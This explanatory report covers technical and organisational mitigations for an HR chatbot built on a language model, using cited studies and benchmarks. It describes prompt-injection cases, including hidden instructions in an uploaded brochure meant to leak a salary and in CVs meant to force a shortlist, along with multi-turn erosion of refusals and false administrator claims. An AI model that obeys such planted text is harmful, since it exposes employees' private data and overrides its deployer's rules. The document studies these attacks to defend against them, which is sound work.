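# Technical and organisational mitigations for language-model applications: the case of an HR chatbot

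## What is an HR chatbot made of, and how are its mitigations divided?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now build many kinds of software on such models, and this software can give false answers, pass on private data or do things nobody asked for. A mitigation is anything that makes such harms less likely or less severe. Some mitigations are technical, which means that software carries them out while the application runs. For example, a check might stop one employee from opening another's file. Others are organisational, or non-technical, and consist of people's duties, agreements or working rules, such as a contract with a supplier or a rule that a second programmer reads all new code.

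Human resources (HR) chatbots need both technical and organisational mitigations. Most of the questions they receive are simple, but the data behind the answers include salaries, sick days and home addresses.

### Who uses HR chatbots

Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, drew on 14 interviews, three group discussions with advisers to employee representatives and a survey of 410 HR managers to study how German companies use AI in HR. They describe chatbots as among the simplest applications, suited to repetitive questions and basic administration. At one large software company, a chatbot took over routine work that clerks had done with lists and spreadsheets, and the clerks lost their jobs. Interviewees also reported that some organisations choose simple chatbots to avoid the duties that the EU's AI Act attaches to high-risk uses such as screening job candidates.

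Britain's Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities (DLUHC) gave six colleagues six weeks to improve any process they liked, and they built the department's first chatbots (DLUHC, 2023). According to UKAuthority's *DLUHC team develops chatbots for HR support*, team members with no coding experience scripted one of them, "HR Harry", by hand. The other used a language model together with the department's HR handbook, and was still in a test environment at the time. A follow-up post (DLUHC, 2023) explains that a scripted bot returns the stored answer most similar to the question, while a language model generates the response it computes as most likely, which can be factually wrong. The team built the chatbots because the HR desk had a backlog of enquiries. In the slides for DLUHC's *Introducing Innovation Squads*, the team also asked whether a digital tool could book annual leave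 on an employee's behalf.

Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026) at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden designed an HR chatbot with a multinational company, which they describe in *Addressing trust requirements in the design of an open-source … chatbot*. They first interviewed six of the company's employees, who all put reliability above everything else. One said that a single wrong answer about remaining vacation days might put them off using the chatbot again.

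### One question, from login to answer

An invented company with 5,000 staff in Germany and Ireland uses a chatbot that answers policy questions, looks up leave balances and files leave requests. The company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the chatbot to use. An application developer, which may be the company's own IT department or an outside vendor, built the chatbot on a foundation model. This is a large model trained for general use, on which other firms build quite different products. The model provider, the firm that trained the model, supplies it as a paid online service.

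An employee in the German office logs in to an HR chatbot with her company account and types, "How many vacation days do I have left?" *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) gives the same sample question for the HR chatbot it analyses. The application gets her employee number and country from the login and keeps both for the rest of the conversation, and nothing she types should change them.

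Before sending her question to the model, the application adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, in front of it. The company's prompt instructs the model to deal only with HR matters, rely on the documents supplied and name its source. The application also adds a list of the functions it can run on request.

The next component is retrieval, which searches company documents or records and adds the results to the model's input. In a common design, software splits the documents into segments and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and picks the segments whose numbers are closest. The prototype that Axetorn and colleagues built takes the six closest segments and has a language model score each one for relevance from 0 to 1. It discards those below 0.6 and returns a polite refusal if none remain.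 In the invented company, the search returns the German leave policy, which entitles employees to 30 days a year.

The model receives all of this as one long text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. If all goes well, it outputs a tool call, which is a request that the application run a function, here the one that looks up a leave balance. It could instead answer "You have 30 days", which would be wrong because that is everyone's entitlement under the policy, and she wants her own balance. The model can only output the name of a function and some details; it cannot open the personnel database itself. The application's code runs the function or rejects the request. Here it uses the employee number from the login, finds that she has taken 19 days, and adds the remaining 11 to the model's input. The model turns the number into a sentence, and the application displays it.

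An application is the whole software product around the model: login, prompts, document search, databases, tools and user interface. The white paper *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, focuses its assessment on the application and the risks of its particular use. These risks can differ even when the model is the same. A mistake about vacation days could harm employees who rely on an HR chatbot, but it would be harmless in an application that might use the same model to write advertising copy.

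The Chalmers test results show that it matters whether an HR chatbot draws on policy text or personal records. In the chatbot by Axetorn and colleagues, users first state whether they are asking about policy or their own data, and a separate component handles each. The researchers asked the policy component "How many vacation days do I get?" and nine rewordings of it. The average share of relevant sentences in the answers fell from 0.860 for the original wording to 0.645 across all ten versions, the largest drop among ten test questions. Another language model scored the answers and sometimes marked them down for citing their source, which users had liked, so the scoring method may account for part of the drop.

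The component for personal data did better on easy questions. It takes the user's employee identifier, fetches the fields the question needs and puts them into a sentence. On eleven questions about the user's own record, each asked 20 times, its average correctness was between 0.970 and 1.000. It fell to 0.640 for a question about monthly salary, because the data held only the annual figure and the chatbot gave that without mentioning the difference. A request for the name behind someone else's employee number scored 0.912. This score measures agreement with an expected answer, so it is not a leak rate. The employees were also fictional, and the researchers had left security measures out of the prototype.

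### Five things that can go wrong

At the invented company, the failures worth planning for look like this:

1. A wrong policy answer: an employee in Dublin asks whether unused leave carries over, and the chatbot answers from the German policy.
2. Disclosure of a colleague's data: an employee asks why a teammate is away and receives the teammate's sick-leave record.
3. An unwanted action: an employee asks how many days would remain after a week off in August, and the chatbot files a request for that week.
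4. Prompt injection through an uploaded document: an employee uploads a training provider's brochure, and a hidden line in it instructs the model to place her salary in a web link.
5. An ordinary software flaw: a programming error shows one employee the leave balance of whoever asked just before.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. It works because the brochure and the system prompt reach the model as parts of the same input. A policy answer may be wrong because the model hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact, or because it faithfully repeats an outdated or misplaced document. DLUHC sums up the need for good source material as "Quality in = quality out". *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) points out that a model with retrieval may still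 mischaracterise its documents or make up information that conflicts with them, so DLUHC goes too far in adding that such a model will answer only from the source it has received.

Several of these failures resemble well-known incidents that Stanley and Lettie collected for MITRE, an American research organisation. Air Canada had to pay a passenger more than $600 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal replied that customers cannot be expected to know which parts of a website are more accurate. A car dealer's chatbot "agreed" to sell a new Chevrolet for one dollar after a user manipulated it with a crafted prompt. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT exposed the titles of users' conversations and some payment details to other users. This last case belongs with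 the fifth failure on the list, and better behaviour by the model would not have prevented the disclosure.

### What one threat analysis found

Liao and colleagues, at KU Leuven in Belgium and the technology company Huawei, listed many more than five failures for a single HR chatbot. They took an open-source chatbot as the baseline and described a version with login, text and voice input, retrieval and internet search. Then they drew it as a data flow diagram, which shows the system's components, its data stores and the flows of information between them.

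Three researchers who specialise in threat modelling, the practice of searching a design for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, examined each interaction in the diagram. They used LINDDUN, an established method that sorts privacy threats into seven types. Some types are obvious, such as identifying a person or disclosing too much data. Others are less obvious, such as "non-repudiation", where a record makes it impossible for someone to deny having said something. Two industry practitioners then reviewed the list of threats.

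The analysis found 127 privacy threats. One arises before the model does anything, when employees unsure of what the chatbot needs may tell it far too much, such as a diagnosis when the dates of absence would do. Another is that the outside firm running the model could link an employee's questions into a profile and use it for advertising or sell it. Non-repudiation is a threat if the system keeps voice recordings and transcripts, because an employee who once asked about something sensitive cannot plausibly deny it later. Liao and colleagues also describe a chatbot that tells an employee her holiday is approved and later denies having said so. At the invented company this would be worse than a wrong balance, since she may have booked a flight in the meantime.

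The 127 entries listed by Liao and colleagues are things that could happen in a design. The list does not measure how often any of them happens, and a more detailed diagram would presumably yield more entries. It also covers only privacy, so it leaves out the case of the Dublin employee who gets the German carry-over rule. It is still valuable as a checklist, especially because published research has mostly covered other risks. Of the papers the team surveyed, 45% dealt with users who extract data from a model's output, and only 13% with leaks that arise when a model works with outside tools or other programs.

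In a second case study, the same team found 98 threats for an AI assistant that books travel and writes messages. Only nine rested on a threat characteristic that the team had added to LINDDUN for generative AI. The other 89 fitted descriptions from the existing method, even though the team had left out interactions unrelated to generative AI. This evidence suggests that most threats to personal data in such systems are of a familiar type, and familiar engineering can do much to address them.

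### Seven mitigations

The table sorts seven common mitigations for the invented company's chatbot. All of them work outside the foundation model, which, for example, cannot verify on its own who has logged in.

| Mitigation | Kind | Who sets it up | When it acts | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control: rules, enforced by software, about who may read or change which data | Technical | Application developer, following the deployer's decisions on who may see what | Each time the application reads or changes data | Disclosure; also limits the damage from prompt injection and unwanted actions |
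| Clarifying question to the user | Technical | Application developer | Before the answer, when a request has more than one reading | Wrong policy answer; unwanted action |
| Confirmation by the user | Technical | Application developer | Just before an action takes effect | Unwanted action, including one that a prompt injection sets off |
| Blocking of known attack patterns | Technical | Application developer, often with a filter from a supplier | When a message or document arrives | Prompt injection |
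| Human oversight | Organisational | Deployer, usually the HR department | Before a decision takes effect, or later on samples and complaints | Wrong policy answer; unwanted action |
| Contracts with suppliers | Organisational | Deployer, with the vendor and the model provider | At signing, and again when something goes wrong | Disclosure through a supplier; software flaws that a supplier must repair |
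| Coding standards | Organisational | Whoever manages the programmers | While programmers write and review code | Software flaws, and the disclosures that follow from them |

The list omits some mitigations, such as correcting the HR handbook and adding a plain notice about what the chatbot cannot do, each of which would prevent many wrong answers. The last two columns also don't show how well each mitigation works, because a mitigation can address a failure and still miss most instances of it.

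Three of the rows don't fit neatly into their category. Confirmation is software, because the application shows the employee a summary ("Leave from 3 to 7 August, 5 days") and waits for a click, but it protects her only if she reads the summary. If she clicks without looking, any wrong dates go to her manager even though the code worked correctly. Human oversight is a duty that the company gives to someone in HR, but that person can't carry it out without a screen that shows the request, the chatbot's answer and the document behind it, and a button that stops the process. A coding standard is a rule for staff, such as "take the employee number from the login, never from the model's output". The rule isn't part of the running chatbot, but it has a technical effect because it changes how the programmers' code behaves.

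The table classifies each mitigation by how it operates while an employee is using the chatbot. If software carries it out, the mitigation counts as technical, even if it needs a person's attention. If it depends on what people have agreed or have a duty to do, it counts as organisational. Other divisions are possible, but this one is practical because it separates mitigations by who can supply them. A technical mitigation needs a developer to change the product, which the company's lawyers and HR managers cannot do, while a contract has to come from those lawyers or managers rather than a developer.

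### Other ways to sort them

Axetorn and colleagues split their requirements in almost the same way, into internal (technical) and external (organisational) ones. Reliability, source citations, data protection and bias reduction are internal, while user education and support for adoption are external. Their split also has borderline cases, though different ones. For example, they class the choice of where to store data as external, although moving a model onto the company's own servers is a technical job.

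Stanley and Lettie's catalogue, LILAC (List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots), starts from 52 incidents grouped into ten categories of risk and offers 30 mitigation strategies. It instead arranges most of the strategies by the phase of a conversation in which they apply: when the user's message arrives, when software matches it to a known type of request, when the model generates text, when software checks that text, when a person reviews it and when the user sees it. A further group covers the website or service as a whole. This order helps a developer see gaps, such as when every safeguard acts on the incoming message and none would catch a false answer.

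LILAC includes five of the seven mitigations. It combines clarifying and confirming in one entry, lists a keyword block list, and covers human involvement as both expert review and transfer to a human agent. It leaves out supplier contracts and coding standards, which fits Stanley and Lettie's decision to exclude incidents in which the chatbot's text generation played no part.

An HR department should not copy LILAC's table of risks and mitigations unchanged. The table does not list access control as a remedy for leaks of sensitive data, or confirmation as a remedy for commitments the deployer never intended, though these are the most obvious uses of the two mitigations for the invented company. This is probably because LILAC deals with chatbots for the general public, which don't draw on personnel files and where access control mainly means age screening or showing different content to different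 groups. Stanley and Lettie also linked a mitigation to a risk whenever they had seen someone apply it that way or could explain to each other how it might help, so the table records informed judgement rather than test results.

IBM's division is closer to the one between technical and organisational mitigations. *Usage Governance Advisor* (Daly, Rooney and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that takes a description of an intended use, fills in a draft questionnaire about it, derives the likely risks and recommends two types of mitigation. These are deployment guardrails, which are real-time filters such as one that catches toxic output, and manual mitigating actions, which are steps for people to take. If nobody has demonstrated a model's limitations, for example, the system recommends asking the developer for a demonstration, working out whether the limitations matter for this use, adding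 guardrails, assessing the output again, and reconsidering the whole use if the result is still unsatisfactory.

Guardrails in this sense are only one kind of technical mitigation. Access control, which determines what data the application can fetch, and confirmation buttons are also technical mitigations, but neither filters the model's text. The two types of mitigation overlap, because "add guardrails" is itself one of the manual steps.

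Daly and colleagues count a risk as resolved only after someone has put the guardrail or action in place, documented it and assessed it. This condition would suit all seven rows of the table. At the invented company, a signed contract requiring the model provider to delete employees' questions after 30 days would not meet it until someone had checked that the provider was deleting them.

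## Why can some mitigations not be built into the foundation model?

Model providers train their models to protect personal data, ignore planted instructions and ask before acting, with considerable success. This training benefits every company that uses the model, and it could reduce how many of the seven mitigations in the table each company needs. However, training cannot replace the other mitigations, for five reasons. Two of them, the model's lack of current facts and legal standing, would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. The other three depend on how people test models, how models process text and who controls them.

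### The model lacks the facts

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and these are the same for every user. Suppose someone asks the invented company's chatbot, "How many vacation days does Jonas have left?" Jonas's manager is allowed to see the answer because she approves his leave, but a colleague is not. Both type the same words, so the question alone does not determine whether the model should answer. The weights also do not contain the day off that Jonas booked this morning, because the training data end at an earlier date.

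In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about deliberate misuse. Their main example is phishing, where an email lures people to a fraudulent web page. The email can look like any other message about a deadline, and the malicious part is the page, which the model never receives. A provider could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They expect their argument to apply less to accidents and prompt injection. The question about Jonas, however, is very close to the phishing case, because the text doesn't contain what makes it harmless or harmful.

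Training the missing facts into a model would require constant retraining, because employees' leave balances change with every booking. It would also create a new way for personal data to leak. According to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, models tend to memorise sensitive items, such as social security numbers, from the data used to adapt them, and a simple question can be enough to extract them.

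Some researchers train access levels into the model instead of attaching them to records. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes one such system, AdapterSwap, which gives each access level its own small set of additional weights and selects among these sets when a request arrives. Even then, something other than the model has to establish who is asking before the system can select the right set.

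The application usually supplies the missing facts in the prompt, for example that the user works in Germany and manages nobody. The lack of facts explains why a model needs this help, but not how well it behaves once it has it.

### A general model has no single purpose to test

Fraunhofer IAIS, in the same white paper, gives three reasons why nobody can show that a foundation model is trustworthy in general:

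1. The evidence is always incomplete. Testers cannot prove mathematically that an AI system is trustworthy, so they collect test results until these are sufficient for the task. A foundation model has an unlimited number of tasks, and no collection of results covers them all.
2. Goals conflict, and only the use can settle which matters more. A very accurate model may reproduce unfair patterns in its data, for example, and making a model safer in one respect can make it worse in another.
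3. The same function carries different risks in different places. Software that detects people in camera images might switch on a porch light or help to run a driverless regional train.

At the invented company, a model that refused every question about illness would protect health data, but it would be useless to an employee with flu who wants to know how to report sick. Another customer of the same provider might run a medical advice service, where the model has to discuss symptoms, so the provider cannot choose one setting that is right for both.

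The company's task is narrow, so it can run tests that the provider cannot. It can write a few hundred questions about German and Irish leave, including the one about carrying over unused days in Dublin, count the chatbot's wrong answers, and decide how many it will tolerate.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of testing "downstream" safety and describes it as the traditional approach of safety engineers, who assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts and speed limits. Work on general models is mostly "upstream", such as testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A model could pass every upstream test and still give the Dublin employee the German rule.

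Providers should still work on safety. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make most sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. Fraunhofer's three reasons are compatible with this because they concern what anyone can demonstrate in advance. A provider can greatly improve a model without being able to show that it is good enough for HR.

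### Instructions and data reach the model as one text

In December 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post in which David C, one of its technical directors, warns security staff against the tempting comparison between the two attacks. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a piece of SQL into a web form that asks for, say, a surname. The website pastes this text into a database command, which can make the database reveal its contents.

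Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never interprets the text as part of the command.

Language models do not formally separate instructions from data. The Fraunhofer white paper illustrates this with the input "Translate from English to French: dog => chien, cheese =>", which a model should continue with "fromage". The task, an example and the word to translate are all in one line. This lack of separation makes models easy to use for new tasks, but it also makes prompt injection possible. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

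Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, or mark which parts of the input are data. In David C's view, these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have it, and there may never be a complete remedy. He recommends "deterministic" safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He also passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. At the invented company, the chatbot would lose its access to salaries as soon as it read the training provider's brochure, because the provider has no right to see them.

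A database permission works in this deterministic way. If an employee's login allows her to read only her own record, the database rejects a request for Jonas's record, however cleverly someone words the message to the chatbot. Permissions can also fail if an administrator sets them wrongly or the software has a bug, but once someone corrects the error, the database rejects the same request every time.

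Training a model to resist an attack only makes the attack less likely to succeed, and attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since some wordings never work on a given model and others nearly always do. The calculation still shows why a 1% failure rate is poor for protecting salary data, even though it would be excellent for answering policy questions.

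### Most deployers rent the model

The fictional company rents its model from a provider, so it cannot change the weights. If the model discusses colleagues too readily, the company can complain to the provider, rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model. The provider may also replace the model with a new version that behaves differently.

This is the weakest of the five reasons, because it depends on a business decision. The company could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on examples from the company's own use. Fraunhofer says fine-tuning takes far less data than building a model from scratch, though it needs more infrastructure than writing prompts. But owning the weights would not give the model today's leave balances or separate instructions from data.

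### A model cannot take on a legal duty

A model cannot be a party to a contract, even one it drafted. It has no money to pay damages, and a court cannot order it to do anything. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information, the airline had to pay damages.

The EU's AI Act also places its requirements on organisations. For high-risk applications, these include risk management, record-keeping and human monitoring, according to Fraunhofer's summary of a 2023 draft. Providers of foundation models have separate requirements, including technical documentation for the firms that build on those models. A company is responsible for these documents even if a model generates some of them.

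Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people like to think of safety as a property of models because it would make responsibility simple. Providers would be liable only if their guarantees failed. At the invented company, an employee whose sick-leave record turns up in a colleague's chat will complain to her employer, whether the fault was in the model, the vendor's code or the permissions. Better models can make such complaints rarer, but the employer will still have to deal with them.

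### Can models keep to an assigned role?

Training has made models much better at following instructions, refusing improper requests and resisting prompt injection, which is the argument for relying on the model. Three kinds of test show how well models do these things when the application gives them the facts they need.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stay within an assigned role. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for HR and one for a bank. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, rules for resisting prompt injection, a standard reply to questions outside its role, and examples.

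Each assistant then received three kinds of question. Fifty were within its role, as three people had confirmed. Another 3,351 were plainly off-topic exam questions from a well-known test of general knowledge. For the third kind, a language model rewrote the exam questions to look like part of the assistant's job while keeping their content. The overall score is the harmonic mean, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), of the share of proper questions that the model accepted, *A*, and the average share of off-topic questions that it refused, *R*. This mean is low if either share is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything.

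The team tested 20 open-weight and six closed models. These are some of the results in English, in percent:

| Model | Accepted proper questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised off-topic questions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
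| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The two best scores are a serious argument for relying on the model itself. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of the disguised questions and accepted nearly all the proper ones, which is probably good enough to keep a chatbot from doing employees' homework. The gap between the two Claude models also shows that models from the same provider can behave differently, so a company may lose good behaviour by switching to a cheaper model.

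The HR assistant did better than average, but one successful attack made the next one easier. On its own, Llama-3.3 refused 68.9% of the disguised questions put to the HR assistant. When Lei and colleagues first asked it a disguised question it was known to answer, then asked another in the same conversation, the refusal rate fell to 2.8%. Mistral's fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. The team ran this experiment only on open-weight models. An application could limit the damage by starting a new conversation after a suspicious message.

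Simple additions to the prompt helped many of the models. In one version, the application adds a line after the user's message telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then respond. This raised Llama-3.3's overall score from 53.9 to 95.0. But with the same line, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 56.6% of proper questions, down from 96.7%. Developers therefore have to test such a line on the model their application will use before they deploy it.

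These experiments also suggest that a company loses less by renting its model than one might expect. Lei and colleagues tried "activation steering", which changes a model's internal values as it runs and so requires access to the weights. It raised the overall score of Microsoft's Phi-4 by 2.6 points for the bank assistant and 3.8 for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. A company can also prompt a rented model to restate the user's question in its shortest form before answering, which raised Phi-4's average over all 21 assistants by 16.7 points. Steering helped two smaller models more, with gains of between 10 and 17 points.

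The main limitation of *OffTopicEval* for an HR chatbot is that off-topic questions are rarely the dangerous ones. Lei and colleagues treat failure on them as a warning sign, reasoning that a model which cannot spot an obviously off-topic exam question should not be trusted with subtler rules. But a request for a colleague's salary is on topic in HR, and a model could do very well on this test without ever having to refuse such a request.

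### Can models respect permissions they have been told about?

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) studies a problem closer to the invented company's. It audits models that screen job applicants when only some users may make exceptions to the hiring rules. The audit covered four open-weight models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025 and the other three are newer, but the audit did not include the leading closed models.

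The researchers used 56 invented CVs for 14 jobs. Half of the CVs lacked three required qualifications. An unauthorised user asked the models to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65% of the time.

The researchers then had the application add the user's identifier, separately from anything the user had typed, and a list of what each type of user may do. Compliance fell to 6%, and to about 1% when the application also replaced the spaces between the user's words with a special character so that the model could distinguish those words from its instructions. Some users claimed in their requests to be administrators, but this rarely worked.

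A model could achieve low figures like these by refusing every exception, so Roy and colleagues also sent requests from users who did have permission. With both protections in place, three of the four models granted all of these requests. GPT-OSS-120B granted no unauthorised or falsely labelled request. These results are good evidence that a model can apply permissions sensibly when the application supplies them.

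Instructions hidden in the CVs, similar to those in the brochure at the invented company, were a harder test. Without protection, three of the four models often followed them. Roy and colleagues report that warnings and marking can cut compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but the effect varied by model. A warning that the CV was data and never a source of instructions was alone enough to stop every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, while Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed the hidden instructions with both the warning and the marking.

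In all 93 cases where an attack reversed a model's decision, the model's explanation also contained a new error, such as listing a qualification the candidate lacked. Someone in HR who read only the explanation might see nothing wrong.

The attacks used fixed wordings, but a real attacker would adjust the wording until something worked, so the true failure rates could be higher. Roy and colleagues propose a design in which the application verifies who the user is and enforces permissions for any action that follows, so that security does not depend on the model alone. At the invented company, if an attack caused the model to request Jonas's record, the application would still not fetch it.

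### Can models keep confidential data to themselves?

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the model can reach data that the user should not see. Salesforce researchers filled a copy of the company's customer-management software with invented records, 29,101 for a firm that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. Models could search these records freely. Some users then asked for other customers' contact details or orders, internal sales figures, or confidential company knowledge such as unpublished pricing strategies. Each firm had 80 questions of each type, and the correct response was always to refuse.

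With the standard system prompt, the nine models tested at the firm that sells to businesses refused between 0% and 2.1% of sensitive requests made as single questions. These low rates mostly illustrate the lack of facts, since the prompt gave no guidance on declining such requests. When the researchers added explicit guidelines to refuse them, GPT-4o mini refused 62.9%, GPT-4o 34.2%, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.2% each, and Llama 4 Maverick 1.7%. Most models also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks with the guidelines, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 38.8% to 33.1%. The guidelines generally worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 47.9%.

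Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also tested in *OffTopicEval*, refused more than 99% of off-topic questions there but fewer than a quarter of the requests for confidential data in this test. The figures are not strictly comparable because the prompts differed, with *OffTopicEval* giving more detailed rules and examples. Still, the results suggest that staying on topic is much easier for a model than withholding on-topic information it can access.

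These models are now old; GPT-4o, for example, dates from 2024. Roy and colleagues got much better results with newer models and clearer permissions, so a current model would probably refuse far more often. The 24% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate for an HR department's own chatbot. But the set-up that made the leaks possible has not changed since 2025. In that set-up, the model has access to every record and only a written instruction protects them.

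Other researchers have tested more complicated permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes OrgAccess, a benchmark of invented organisations and their hierarchies, on which even GPT-4.1 struggled when several access rules applied at once. Real HR rules often combine like this. For example, a manager in Dublin may see her team's leave dates but not their diagnoses, and may lose access to an employee's record when that employee moves to another team.

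Such tests have to count two kinds of error, as *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) points out for models that write database queries. A model may break the access rules, or it may reject a query that the permitted data could answer. At the invented company, the chatbot would make the second error if it refused to tell an employee her own leave balance. This is less serious than a breach, but people will stop using the chatbot if it happens often.

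### Where each of the seven mitigations belongs

The seven mitigations can be sorted by how much of the work a model can do, based on the five reasons and the test results.

| Mitigation | Role of the model | What has to come from outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Can perform it if told the facts | The user's country, the policies that apply and the details a request needs |
| Confirmation by the user | Can only assist, by wording the summary | Code that holds the request until the employee clicks |
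| Blocking of known attack patterns | Can only assist, through training to ignore planted instructions | A filter on incoming text, and limits on the damage when an attack gets through |
| Human oversight | Can only assist, by flagging doubtful cases | A person with the authority to overrule the chatbot |
| Access control | Must lie outside the model | Login, permissions and the code that enforces them |
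| Contracts with suppliers | Must lie outside the model | Companies that can make promises and pay damages |
| Coding standards | Must lie outside the model | Managers who adopt the rules and programmers who follow them |

A model can ask clarifying questions on its own, because this takes only language and the relevant facts. If an employee asks whether unused leave carries over and the application has not supplied her country, the model can ask whether she works in Germany or Ireland. Models do not always ask when they should. Huang and colleagues examined 20 tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed in conversations where users gave information bit by bit, and in nine of them the model had not obtained everything it needed. Models that did better overall also tended to ask more questions, so this skill will probably improve as models do.

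A model that has the facts can also refuse to disclose them. Refusal is useful as a second layer behind access control. If an employee asks for Jonas's salary, a polite refusal that explains the rule is better than a database error message. But refusal should not be the only protection. If access control keeps the application from fetching the salary, the chatbot cannot disclose it.

In the three cases where the model can only assist, something else must be able to stop it. The employee's click can stop a wrong request only if the application takes the dates in the summary from the request itself. If the model writes them, a planted instruction could make it describe a different request from the one it is about to file. A model can flag a complaint as urgent, but someone in HR has to read the complaint and have the power to reverse the decision.

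The row on coding standards applies to the model inside the running chatbot, which cannot repair the code around it. Language models now write and review a great deal of software, and a coding tool could check whether the chatbot's code takes the employee number from the login. That would be a separate use of a model, before the chatbot goes into service.

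## How can the chatbot be kept from data an employee may not see?

An HR portal shows an employee only her own payslip because it checks who she is before it fetches any data. A chatbot needs the same check on every source it reads, because it often draws on several for one answer, and data can leak through any source left unchecked.

### From login to search result

In the invented company's chatbot, access control takes five steps:

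1. The employee logs in through the company's identity service, which also handles her email account. The service issues a token, a digitally signed pass that contains her employee number. The application verifies the signature, so it would notice if anyone had altered the number.
2. The application passes her identity to every data source it queries. A tempting shortcut is to give the chatbot one account that can read everything. All requests would then reach the personnel database from the same account, and the database could not treat an employee differently from her manager.
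3. The search engine filters documents by permission before it ranks them. Each segment in its index carries a list of the groups that may read the original document. If the engine picked the six closest segments first and removed the forbidden ones afterwards, a question about pay might leave nothing, even with a permitted document in seventh place.
4. The personnel database applies row-level rules, which decide for each record whether this user may have it. The rule for salaries might be "return a row only if it belongs to the user or to someone who reports to the user". It applies to every query, including a badly written one.
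5. The server, not the model, sets the employee number in tool calls. The function that looks up a leave balance has no field for a number, so the model can only request the function, and the server adds the number from the token. Managers get a version that accepts a name, and the server checks that this person reports to them before it runs the function.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the rule behind these steps, which is that the application should have at most the access rights of its user, and fewer where possible. According to *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), when only a secret document could answer a question, the search should ideally return no relevant results to a user without clearance, so the model has to reply that it doesn't know.

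### Two people ask what the team earns

Suppose Jonas and his manager both type "What does my team earn?" Company rules let the manager see the pay of the six people who report to her, including Jonas, but Jonas may see only his own.

One possible design fetches all seven salaries whether the manager or Jonas asks, and adds a line to the prompt saying that only managers may see other people's pay. The manager gets her answer, and Jonas probably gets a refusal, since current models usually apply permissions correctly when the application supplies them. But the model's input already contains six salaries that he has no right to see, and he can rephrase his question as often as he likes.

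In the other design, the application queries the database under each person's identity. Under the row-level rule, the database returns seven rows for the manager and one for Jonas. The model receives only his own salary, say €54,000, and can truthfully answer that it has no pay data for the rest of the team. Jonas can't get the other salaries by rephrasing his question, because the database never sent them to the model.

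This second design takes more work because someone has to record who reports to whom and keep the record current. If Jonas changes teams on Monday and HR doesn't update the record until Friday, his former manager can still look up his pay in the meantime.

Stored answers can also undo the application's protection. Some applications save money by reusing an earlier answer when the same question comes in again. Jonas and his manager typed the same question, so a store that looks up answers by the question alone would give him her answer. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, lists stored questions and answers among the places where data can leak. Each employee therefore needs a separate store.

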